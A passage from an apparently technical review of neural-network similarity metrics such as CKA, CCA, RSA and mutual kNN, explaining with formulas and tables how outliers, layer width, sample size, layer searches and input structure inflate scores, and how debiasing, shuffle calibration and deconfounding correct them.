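An outlier can also make unrelated networks look similar, which is a more serious error. For example, suppose two networks with 10 units each represent 1,000 inputs, and every value in both representations is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The same input is then displaced by a distance c in both networks. The direction can differ between the networks because CKA ignores rotation.

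In each network, the squared activations along any direction add up to about n, and the displaced direction gets an extra c². The denominator of CKA is therefore about (n + c²)² + (d − 1)n². The numerator sums the squares of the d² inner products between units of the two networks. Each of these adds up n unrelated products and has an average square of n, for a total of nd². The inner product between the two displaced directions gets an extra c² from the outlier, which contributes c⁴ once squared. So

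CKA ≈ (c⁴ + nd²) / ((n + c²)² + (d − 1)n²)

As c grows, this approaches 1 regardless of the other 999 inputs. Displacing m inputs together has the same effect as displacing one input √m times as far, so each input in a group can move much less for the same effect. The table gives values for this example, in which an input typically lies 3.2 from the center. Its last column uses the unbiased estimator, a corrected version of CKA.

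| Displaced inputs | Distance c | Multiple of the typical length | CKA | CKA with the unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 | 0.07 | about 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 32 | 0.77 | about 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 63 | 0.95 | about 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 9.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The unbiased estimator leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself, and adjusts the centering to match. Gröger and colleagues recommend it to counter the inflation that comes from small samples. It also reduces the effect of a lone outlier, because the c⁴ in the numerator comes entirely from one diagonal entry, which is c² in each network. The other entries in the outlier's row grow only in proportion to c, and for unrelated networks their products mostly cancel. But at c = 100, the outlier's row and column still supply two thirds of the denominator, so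 the score mainly measures whether the other inputs line up with the outlier in the same way in both networks.

The correction fails when a group of inputs is displaced in the same direction, because it removes only the diagonal entries. Twenty such inputs produce 400 large entries, counting each input's pairing with itself, and only 20 of these lie on the diagonal. The other 380 remain, so the score stays at 0.87.

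An outlying input can distort RSA more or less than CKA, depending on how RSA correlates the two lists of distances. When one input is displaced by 100 in both networks, an ordinary correlation between the lists of Euclidean distances is about 0.95, because the same 999 pairs have very large distances in both. A rank correlation stays below 0.01, because it uses only the order of the distances, not their size. Those 999 pairs still take the top ranks in both lists, but they are only 0.2 percent of all pairs.

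### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

The best-documented case of a group of inputs displaced together comes from image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues compared all the layers within one very deep or very wide network and found long runs of consecutive layers with CKA close to 1, which show up as bright squares on a heat map of the scores. They call this pattern the block structure, and it appears in networks that are large relative to their training set. The high scores could mean that dozens of layers do nearly the same thing.

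A small group of images produced the blocks. Most images had small values on the first principal component of these layers, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median, and the same few did so in every layer of the block. Nguyen and colleagues call them dominant datapoints. In one 164-layer network, they all had blue backgrounds. In a second network that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue squares activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs they came from, while plain white squares had much less effect. In networks trained on scans of lymph node tissue, the dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background.

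When the researchers removed the 10 percent most dominant images and recomputed CKA, the blocks vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing the top 1 percent was enough. They used the unbiased estimator throughout, on batches of 256 images. A batch would include about 25 images from the top 10 percent, which is too many for the estimator's correction to remove their effect.

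The dominant images raised similarity between layers of the same network but lowered it between networks trained from different seeds. Layers in a block were very similar to each other but very different from the corresponding layers of a network with another seed, because the dominant images were blue in one network and white in the other. Training methods that weakened the blocks also made networks from different seeds more similar. One of these methods penalized any layer whose first component held more than 20 percent of the variance, and it did not reduce accuracy. The dominant images therefore probably caused some of the apparent difference between seeds, although the training methods may also have changed other things.

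Outliers that vary with the seed are a reason to trust high scores between networks, but in language models the outliers are largely the same from one network to the next. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small image datasets and left language models for later work.

### Very large activations in language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. A few of these activations are far larger than the rest, usually at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied GPT-2 models with layer normalization (a step that rescales activations) and found that the length of the first token's vector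 grew from about 500 to 3,600 in a single early layer. That is close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors.

These activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested what makes a token a sink by taking the special marker that many models put at the beginning of every text and swapping it with the sixteenth token. The marker still acted as a sink, but so did the token that now came first, although the strength of the effect varied between models. Two models that read the same text are therefore likely to have the same outlier.

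The outliers also resemble one another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the outlying token's activations point in much the same direction across texts from different tasks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a speech-recognition model built on Llama and found sinks in the middle of the sequence as well as at the start. The middle sinks pointed in the same direction as the opening marker.

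A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose two models process many texts of 512 tokens each, with each token as a separate row. In both models, the first token of each text lies ten times as far out as the others, always in the same direction. The remaining activations spread evenly over 100 dimensions and are unrelated between the models. CKA is then about 0.73, although only one row in 512 is an outlier. The unbiased estimator gives practically the same value because every text adds another outlier.

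Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models in *LastOPD*. They compared Qwen3-4B with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, token by token, on 200 texts. CKA between middle layers reached 0.99, although the larger model solved 83 percent of the problems on the MATH-500 mathematics test and the smaller one solved 24 percent. CKA averaged 0.98 across pairs of middle layers and varied little, so almost any middle layer of one model matched almost any middle layer of the other. This block structure spans two networks, which was not the case in the image classifiers.

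Yang and colleagues traced the high scores to a few units. In each of the five models they examined, the largest unit had an average activation 32 to 83 times that of the median unit. When they removed the top 1 percent of units from each model and recomputed CKA, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, as expected of a meaningful comparison. The last layers still matched poorly, with a score of 0.38. Because they removed units rather than tokens, their test does not show that first tokens were responsible. However, centering subtracts each unit's average, so a unit can dominate CKA only if its activation is much larger on some tokens than on others. The first token is the obvious candidate for such a large activation.

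The same outliers also inflate similarity scores between layers of one model. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the sink token's activations hardly change direction from layer to layer, while those of other tokens change direction more.

In a closely related problem, a few units can dominate the cosine similarity between tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five units account for most of the variation in this measure in several language models, and that removing a single unit often completely changed which pairs of tokens were similar. The models' behavior did not depend much on these units, which seemed to handle things like punctuation and position.

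When two models both single out the first token, they share a real similarity, and a metric that registers it isn't malfunctioning. But that similarity has little to do with the content of the text, and a model may not need the outlier. In the versions of GPT-2 that *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* ran without layer normalization, the first token's vector kept a moderate length of 300 to 500 through all layers. Convergence claims are about how networks represent cats, cars or colors, and a score of 0.99 that rests on the first token is almost no evidence about those.

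The problem is smaller when each row is the average of a text's activations over its tokens. Unless the texts differ a lot in length, the first token then adds nearly the same amount to every row, and centering removes most of it.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop the outlying inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues did, or to leave out the first token of every text. Computing the score both ways takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two results means that the dropped inputs strongly affect the score. But there is no natural cutoff, as the difference between 1 and 10 percent in otherwise identical networks shows. The dropped images are also real data. A network that responds strongly to blue backgrounds has learned something about its training set, and a score computed without those images reflects only how it represents the others.

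Some researchers drop units instead. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text, removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. This works if the outliers are confined to a few units, but a rotation would spread them over many, so the procedure is not invariant to rotation as CKA is. Dropping units can also remove useful information. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the larger one's activations as well as its predictions. When they left the largest units out of the imitation target, the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56 to 45 percent.

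*All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardization, which rescales every unit to the same variance. This keeps any one unit from dominating the score, but it gives units that carry mostly noise the same weight as the rest, which was also the problem with CCA.

Rank-based scores limit the influence of any input. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two. The triplet index is the share of cases in which both networks agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. The quadruplet index is the share in which they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. Unrelated networks score about 1/2 on either index, whatever the number of inputs or units. If 2 percent of 1,000 inputs are outliers, about 94 percent of all triplets contain none of them, so the outliers can shift the triplet index by at most 0.06.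 Shared outliers could raise the score of two unrelated networks from 0.50 to 0.53 at most, compared with 0.87 for CKA in the table.

Soares and colleagues tested this by displacing 2 percent of the inputs in one of two identical copies. The triplet index stayed near 0.94 on artificial data, while CKA and mutual kNN fell almost to zero. The drop in mutual kNN is surprising, since that metric compares only neighbors. It occurred because they measured closeness by inner products, which are large for any input whose activation vector has a large norm, so the outliers appeared in the other inputs' neighbor lists. This cannot happen with ordinary distances, because an input far from all the others is not among their nearest neighbors.

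Using ranks also has a drawback, since ranks discard sizes. Soares and colleagues give an example with two distant pairs of points in which halving the gap within one pair leaves the triplet index at a perfect 1 but lowers the quadruplet index to 1/3. On brain recordings without such extreme outliers, using ranks may change little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that RSA with and without ranks gave nearly identical maps of which brain regions resemble artificial networks (a correlation of 0.99 across regions). CKA correlated with ordinary RSA at 0.91 and overstated one region, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

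Another approach is to compare only nearby inputs. The RBF kernel does this if its bandwidth, the distance over which similarity falls off, is small. In the test with two clouds of points, Davari and colleagues found that a bandwidth equal to the median distance between inputs did not keep the score from changing. A bandwidth of a fifth of the median left the score unchanged, but they consider that setting much less informative because it captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

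Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, propose MKA, a metric that replaces the Gram matrix with a table that keeps only each input's k nearest neighbors, gives closer neighbors more weight, and scales every row to the same total. An outlier's row therefore can't count for more than any other row. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, restricting CKA to nearest neighbors without the other changes made the blocks in the later layers much fainter, and MKA made them fainter still.

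But a metric that compares only neighborhoods does not measure how those neighborhoods are arranged. Soares and colleagues moved one of three tight clusters to a completely different place, and mutual kNN remained at 1. Global metrics can instead miss local changes. When Soares and colleagues shuffled the points inside one of two very distant clusters, CKA still approached 1 because the distance between the clusters outweighed everything else.

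Islam and colleagues also ran their metric, MKA, on a benchmark that checks, for example, whether networks with higher similarity scores make more similar predictions. MKA came out ahead on image networks, but ordinary CKA clearly won on the language models BERT and ALBERT. The robust variants might have been expected to do better there, since large activations are common in language models. But the benchmark, like the layer-matching test that favored CKA, mostly checks rankings, and a shared outlier doesn't change rankings if it raises every pair's score by a similar amount.

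## How wide layers, small samples and layer searches inflate scores

Two representations with no outliers, no dominant component and nothing in common can still score well above zero. The average score for such pairs, called the null baseline, depends on the metric, the width of the layers and the number of inputs. Reporting only the best match among many layers raises this baseline further. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, so scores can rise with model size even if real similarity doesn't.

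### Why unrelated layers have a positive CKA

The diagonal of a Gram matrix compares each input with itself, so its entries are positive in any network. When two networks have nothing in common, the products of their off-diagonal entries vary in sign and mostly cancel, but the products of their diagonal entries are all positive and add up. The diagonal matters more as layers get wider. If a layer has d units, each with variance 1, the diagonal entries are close to d, while the other entries are typically about √d in size. In a very wide layer, different inputs are therefore nearly perpendicular, and two unrelated Gram matrices look almost the same.

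The baseline is easy to calculate for isotropic Gaussian data, in which every value comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. For two layers of width d, the numerator of CKA is about nd², as in the example with the displaced input. Without the displacement, the denominator there was about dn². In wide layers, the inner products between different units of the same network also count and add about d²n, so

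CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

The baseline is 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs and 0.89 when the width is eight times that number. If the two layers differ in width, the baseline is the geometric mean of the values for each width. When Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, the ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8.

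In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two unrelated random matrices. They kept one at 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units and widened the other from 10 to 250,000 units. By the formula above, this raises CKA from 0.07 to 0.71.

Width also inflates the score of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues analyze two layers in which each unit of one shares part of its signal with a unit of the other. If s is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the score on n inputs is about

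CKA ≈ s + (1 − s) · d / (n + d)

With s = 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, CKA is about 0.63 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.92 for layers of 8,192 units. A plot of these scores against model size would appear to show convergence, although the real similarity is the same at both widths.

Real layers inflate less than this because their variance is uneven. In the formula for the baseline, the effective dimension D from the discussion of outliers takes the place of the width:

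CKA ≈ D / (n + D)

The earlier example with one large component and a hundred small ones has 101 directions but an effective dimension of about 4. A layer with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.80 if its variance were spread evenly. The dominant components that make CKA insensitive to the smaller ones therefore also reduce the similarity it reports by chance.

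Gröger and colleagues compared image models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ mainly in width. With the number of images fixed at 1,024, the similarity score that unrelated pairings could reach by chance rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88).

### Baselines of the other metrics

CCA inflates faster because it gives every direction the same weight. After centering, each unit's list of activations is a direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and a network's d units span a d-dimensional part of that space. On average, a random direction has a share d/(n − 1) of its squared length inside that part. For unrelated layers, therefore,

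expected mean squared CCA = d / (n − 1)

where d is the width of the wider layer. For 768 units, the width of BERT base, and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.75. Getting it down to 0.05 takes about 15,000 inputs. Uneven variance doesn't help, since CCA ignores variance.

A similarity score that ignores every invertible linear map contains no information when a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs and its responses to them are linearly independent, because a linear map can then move the inputs into any arrangement. This is one of Kornblith and colleagues' objections to such scores. More inputs would solve the problem, but some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in their training set.

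In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, PWCCA scores for unrelated data came close to the maximum once the layer width d reached the number of inputs n. Mean CCA peaked there and then declined in proportion to n/d. That decline probably comes from averaging over all d units when at most n − 1 correlations can be nonzero, so it does not mean the metric works again in very wide layers. SVCCA hardly changed with width because their version kept a fixed number of components. The usual rule of keeping 99 percent of the variance offers less protection, since a wider layer may need more components to reach that share.

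The table gives baselines for unrelated isotropic data.

| Metric | Baseline | 768 units, 1,024 inputs | 768 units, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | d/(n + d) | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | d/(n − 1) | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| SVCCA with 100 components, mean squared correlation | 100/(n − 1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Normalized Procrustes similarity | about 0.85 · √(d/n) if d is much smaller than n | 0.67 | 0.23 |
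| RSA | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Procrustes did well in the tests with deleted components and synthetic brain data, but it needs many more inputs than CKA before its score for unrelated layers gets close to zero. Its overlap term sums singular values without squaring them, so many slight chance agreements add up to a large total. Even with 10,000 inputs, unrelated layers can have a Procrustes similarity of 0.23.

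RSA avoids the problem because it doesn't compare each input with itself, and because a correlation subtracts each list's average dissimilarity before comparing the lists.

The baseline of mutual kNN doesn't depend on width either. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbors in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbors in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The researcher can use the same k for every model, whereas each model's architecture fixes its width d. A large k raises the baseline, which is about 0.10 with 1,024 inputs and k = 100.

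### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs. Even if all the pairs are unrelated, their scores vary by chance, and the highest of the 768 will be above average.

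Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this inflation. If the scores of unrelated pairs have an average of at most μ, and the probability of exceeding μ falls off at least as fast as in a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + C · σ · √(log M)

for a constant C, which can be 3. The pairs don't have to be independent, which is important because neighboring layers usually resemble each other. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from two networks with 2 layers each (4 pairs) to two with 128 layers each (16,384 pairs) multiplies the second term by about 2.6.

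The same paper shows the effect in a simulation with random, unrelated layers whose width was eight times the number of inputs. The maximum CKA was systematically higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2.

The size of this effect depends on σ. For isotropic Gaussian data, the CKA of unrelated layers has a standard deviation of at most about 1.4/n, and the highest of 1,000 independent draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The search therefore adds less than 0.005 with 1,024 inputs, but up to about 0.05 with 100. Mutual kNN with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs has a standard deviation of roughly 0.001, so the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would score about 0.013 instead of 0.010. This is far below Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16, so the search alone cannot explain that score.

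Chance can inflate scores more in real layers than this calculation suggests. Outlying inputs make chance scores vary more. The baseline can also differ between layers because their effective dimensions differ, so searching for the highest score tends to select pairs of layers with high baselines.

### Null calibration

Formulas for the baseline depend on assumptions that real activations violate. Gröger and colleagues instead measure the baseline on the activations themselves, by shuffling how inputs are matched between the two networks. A researcher who reports the best CKA over all layer pairs of networks A and B would apply this method as follows.

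1. Compute the best CKA in the ordinary way.
2. Put the rows of network B in a random order, using the same order for all its layers. The row that contains A's response to a cat may now contain B's response to a truck.
3. Recompute the whole reported statistic: the CKA of every layer pair, and then the highest of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled results together with the real one and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
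6. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

calibrated score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07, so most of the apparently moderate similarity was within the range of chance.

Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the two networks but preserves each network's geometry, including its width, uneven variances and outliers. The procedure therefore works for any metric. It also yields a p-value, the share of the combined results at least as high as the real one.

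The formula for layers with a shared signal gives a reason for dividing by 1 − τ. In that formula, the observed score is s + (1 − s)b, where b is the baseline, so s = (observed − b)/(1 − b). The calibrated score has the same form but replaces the average, b, with the 95 percent threshold, τ, which makes it slightly too low. A calibrated score of 0 therefore means that the test found no similarity above chance, though some may still exist.

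A researcher can easily get step 3 wrong by calibrating each layer pair separately and then reporting the highest calibrated score. About 5 percent of unrelated pairs exceed their own thresholds, or 50 pairs out of 1,000, so the highest score would nearly always be positive. In the simulation with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that this shortcut still inflated the result as depth increased, whereas calibrating the maximum itself did not.

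The four inputs in the example, cat, dog, car and truck, have only 24 possible orders, so we can check every shuffle. Eight orders, including the correct one, give a CKA of 0.86 between networks A and B, eight give 0.69 and eight give 0.17, for an average of 0.57. A third of all orders score as high as the correct one, and the calibrated score is 0. Networks A and B do make the same two distinctions, but four inputs are too few to show it.

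CKA's average over all possible orders also has an exact formula:

average shuffled CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two representations, measured on the inputs used. Here they are 2 and 1.47, which again gives 0.57. A reader who knows the effective dimensions behind a published CKA score can therefore calculate its chance level without access to the networks.

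Gröger and colleagues tested their calibration method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, using Gaussian distributions and distributions with more extreme values. When the two representations were unrelated, the method reported similarity in at most about 5 percent of cases, as intended, whatever the ratio of width to inputs. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. The method could detect a signal under more noise when the signal was spread over 10 dimensions than when it was in only one. When noise completely hid the signal, uncalibrated scores stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

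The shuffles take little compute for metrics based on Gram matrices or neighbor lists, because each one only relabels the rows of a table that already exists. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mutual kNN. But 200 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/201, so Gröger and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 for a paper's main results.

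Calibration cannot make a metric reliable if its threshold is close to its maximum. If the threshold is 0.90, an observed score of 0.95 becomes 0.50, and an error of 0.01 in the observed score becomes an error of 0.10. If the threshold is 1, as it is for CCA when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the formula divides by zero. The researcher then needs more inputs, fewer dimensions or another metric.

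Calibration also doesn't remove the distortions that dominant components and shared outliers cause. Two otherwise unrelated networks had a CKA of 0.95 when the same one of 1,000 inputs was an outlier in both. A random shuffle lines up the two outliers only once in 1,000 times, so the threshold stays low and the calibrated score is still about 0.95. Calibration by shuffling also preserves any similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs. It can still change conclusions. On Huh and colleagues' models, calibration largely flattened the rise in CKA with capability but left the rise in mutual kNN intact.

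### Debiased CKA

The unbiased estimator from the discussion of outliers, which papers often call debiased CKA, is a faster correction. It leaves out the diagonal entries, which cause the inflation. For unrelated layers, it averages about zero at any width and can be slightly negative. In the experiment with random matrices, Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed at zero while ordinary CKA rose.

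The correction makes a large difference in neuroscience, where inputs are scarce. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. The brain regions averaged between 112 and 997 voxels (small volumes of tissue). For random data of those sizes, the baseline formula gives the largest region about twice the CKA of the smallest, whichever network layer they are compared with. With the real scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order of images than for a shuffled one, in every region and every layer of ResNet18. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled scans and small but positive for the correct order in several regions. Debiased CKA also reproduced the established finding, hidden by ordinary CKA, that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones.

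Debiased CKA has an error of its own when the units are a sample from a larger population. An electrode array, for instance, records a few hundred of the many neurons in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the denominator of CKA is then too large, because it compares each recorded neuron with itself. For two recordings of Q neurons each, from populations with effective dimension D, debiased CKA is on average about

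true CKA · Q / (Q + D − 1)

If Q is 100 and D is 101, two recordings from the same population score 0.5 instead of 1. So ordinary CKA can be too high because there are few inputs, while debiased CKA is too low because there are few neurons. Chun and colleagues criticize Murphy and colleagues for treating the zero score on random data as evidence that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of neurons. The remaining error multiplies the true score, which is zero for random data, so random data cannot reveal it.

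Their estimator also leaves out comparisons of each neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys by splitting the electrodes in one brain region into two groups, which should match perfectly. The new estimator gave values close to 1 even with few electrodes, whereas ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low. Between the two monkeys, it gave about 0.6 for the early visual area V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects.

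For artificial networks, this second correction is usually unnecessary, because researchers can record every unit in a layer. When Gröger and colleagues applied all three methods to synthetic data with a shared signal, calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely, but Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the estimator's design, which targets a dependence between units that the synthetic data did not contain.

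Neither estimator corrects for a layer search. Debiased scores of unrelated pairs vary around zero, so the highest of several hundred is still positive. A researcher who reports a maximum can use debiased CKA, but still needs to shuffle the inputs and recompute the maximum.

The term "debiased" is also slightly inaccurate. The corrections make the numerator of CKA and the two terms in its denominator right on average, but not their ratio. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They propose measuring the squared distance between the two Gram matrices instead, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. However, this distance has no fixed maximum and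 depends on the scale of each network's activations, so it is harder to compare across models.

Xiong and colleagues also object that a zero point found by resampling does not correct the bias from sampling inputs or neurons. This seems right for neurons, because shuffling rows estimates what unrelated recordings would score, but not how much higher the score would be if the researcher had recorded the whole region. The objection is weaker for artificial networks with every unit recorded, where rescaling removed the inflation in the shared-signal example.

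### Inputs that come in groups

Null calibration assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the networks have nothing in common, the true pairing of rows is statistically no different from a random pairing. This is reasonable for photographs picked independently, but not for successive frames of a video, several photographs of the same object or paragraphs from the same article.

Suppose 1,000 images consist of 50 objects with 20 nearly identical photographs each. Two networks, each with 50 units, place the photographs of an object at almost the same point but arrange the objects in unrelated ways, with no direction favored. The comparison effectively has only 50 inputs, so CKA is about 50/(50 + 50), or 0.5. Shuffling individual photographs scatters each object's photographs across the set. Both representations have an effective dimension of about 25, so the average shuffled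 CKA is 25/999, or 0.03. The calibrated score is therefore close to 0.5, even though the networks share only the grouping of near-duplicates.

Gröger and colleagues note that restricted shuffles restore the guarantee against false positives. In this example, the researcher would keep each object's 20 photographs together and shuffle only the objects. The average shuffled CKA is then 25/49, or 0.51, and the apparent similarity disappears.

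The right shuffle depends on the claim. Shuffling single photographs tests whether two networks both group photographs of the same object together. To test whether the networks relate different objects in the same way, researchers have to shuffle whole objects, and the number of objects then limits how much the test can detect.

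## Similarity that comes from the inputs and not from learning

Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, so almost any network, trained or not, will respond to them in similar ways. Two networks can therefore represent the same inputs as alike just because those inputs were already similar. Null calibration does not detect this, because shuffling destroys similarity that comes from the inputs as well as similarity that comes from learning. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare trained networks with untrained ones or with the raw inputs.

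### Why untrained networks agree

Take a layer of d units with random weights and no nonlinearity. Each unit multiplies an input by its weights and adds up the results. If we multiply a unit's responses to two inputs, the product is on average proportional to the inner product of the raw inputs. The layer's Gram matrix sums d such products for every pair of inputs, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a multiple of the inputs' own Gram matrix as the layer widens. A second random layer approaches the same matrix. If the weights are Gaussian and the centered inputs have effective dimension D, the score between the two layers is

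CKA ≈ d / (d + D + 1)

With D = 10, this score is 0.85 for 64 units and 0.98 for 512. Collecting more inputs doesn't lower it, although it would lower the score for unrelated representations. With 1,000 inputs, the average shuffled score is about 0.01, so calibration leaves the 0.98 almost unchanged. The score also rises with width, so increasingly wide untrained networks would appear to converge.

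Adding a nonlinearity changes which function of the inputs the Gram matrix approaches, but the Gram matrices of two networks with the same design still approach the same function. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this explanation for random-feature networks and says the universality of trained representations may also come from the structure of the data. This is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis if the networks learn that structure, but structure that a network passes on without learning anything is a problem for convergence claims.

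### Regressing out the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared their first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The CKA between the random networks was 0.99, but between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 it was only 0.95. Twenty images are few enough to inflate both scores, but the random pair should still have scored lower than the trained pair.

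Their correction treats the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder. With K₀ as the Gram matrix of the inputs and K as that of a layer,

corrected K = K − αK₀, with α = Σ K₀,ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ K₀,ᵢⱼ²

The correction is a least-squares regression of one table on the other. The result can have components with negative variance, which no real representation has, so the method deletes them and rescales the rest. It then computes CKA between the corrected tables. For RSA, the same regression is applied to tables of distances, and no deletion is needed. The correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected.

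The table gives the results of further tests. In the first, Cui and colleagues checked how often a network trained on ImageNet (a large set of labeled photographs) and one trained on CIFAR-10 scored clearly higher in similarity than pairs of random networks. In the second, they added increasing noise to a network and checked whether its similarity to the original fell as the noise grew, across 19 kinds of image corruption.

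| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs distinguished from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of adjacent noise levels distinguished | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with similarity between image domains | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with similarity between languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with similarity in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The improvement in the first test came from the early layers. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA distinguished every trained pair and ordinary CKA distinguished none. Neither distinguished any in the last four blocks. Cui and colleagues assumed that the two kinds of trained network compute similar things in their early layers. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it.

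Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected the copies for languages less like English to move further from the original. Measured with CKA, those copies appeared to move less, because the researchers computed each score on sentences in the copy's own language, and the structure of those sentences affected the score.

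The last row matters more for convergence claims because it relates similarity scores to behavior. Cui and colleagues compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between similarity scores and behavior was weak before the correction and barely changed after it. They say that ordinary CKA is adequate for comparing networks on a single dataset, and that their method is mainly useful when the datasets differ.

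### What the correction removes and what it leaves

Some input structure is worth preserving. If animals look more like each other than like vehicles, a good classifier should represent them similarly, and regressing out input similarity also removes this agreement between networks.

Suppose the raw versions of the four inputs from the first example are arranged as in network A. The regression then subtracts 10 from each of network B's two components, which had sizes 16 (animals against vehicles) and 4 (small against large). That leaves 6 and −6, and the method deletes the negative component. The corrected table therefore loses the size distinction, although B preserves it. Between B and a network that ignores size completely, ordinary CKA is 0.97 but corrected CKA is 1, so the correction hides a real difference. If a network reproduces the inputs exactly, nothing remains after the regression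 and the score is undefined.

The correction can also leave too much. Let s be the CKA between two networks, and a and b their CKA with the raw inputs. Before the deletion step,

corrected CKA = (s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Statisticians call this a partial correlation. Two very wide untrained networks with the same nonlinearity have nearly identical Gram matrices, so s is close to 1 and a equals b. The corrected score is also close to 1, because the regression removes only the part of each Gram matrix that is proportional to the input table, and a nonlinear layer also changes that table in a way that both networks share.

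Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of input structure may be hard to separate from other sources of similarity, especially in deeper layers. They tried regressing out the previous layer instead of the inputs, which helped in deep blocks. However, this method also discards whatever the earlier layers contributed. They also note that in some neuroscience applications, input structure is part of what researchers want to measure.

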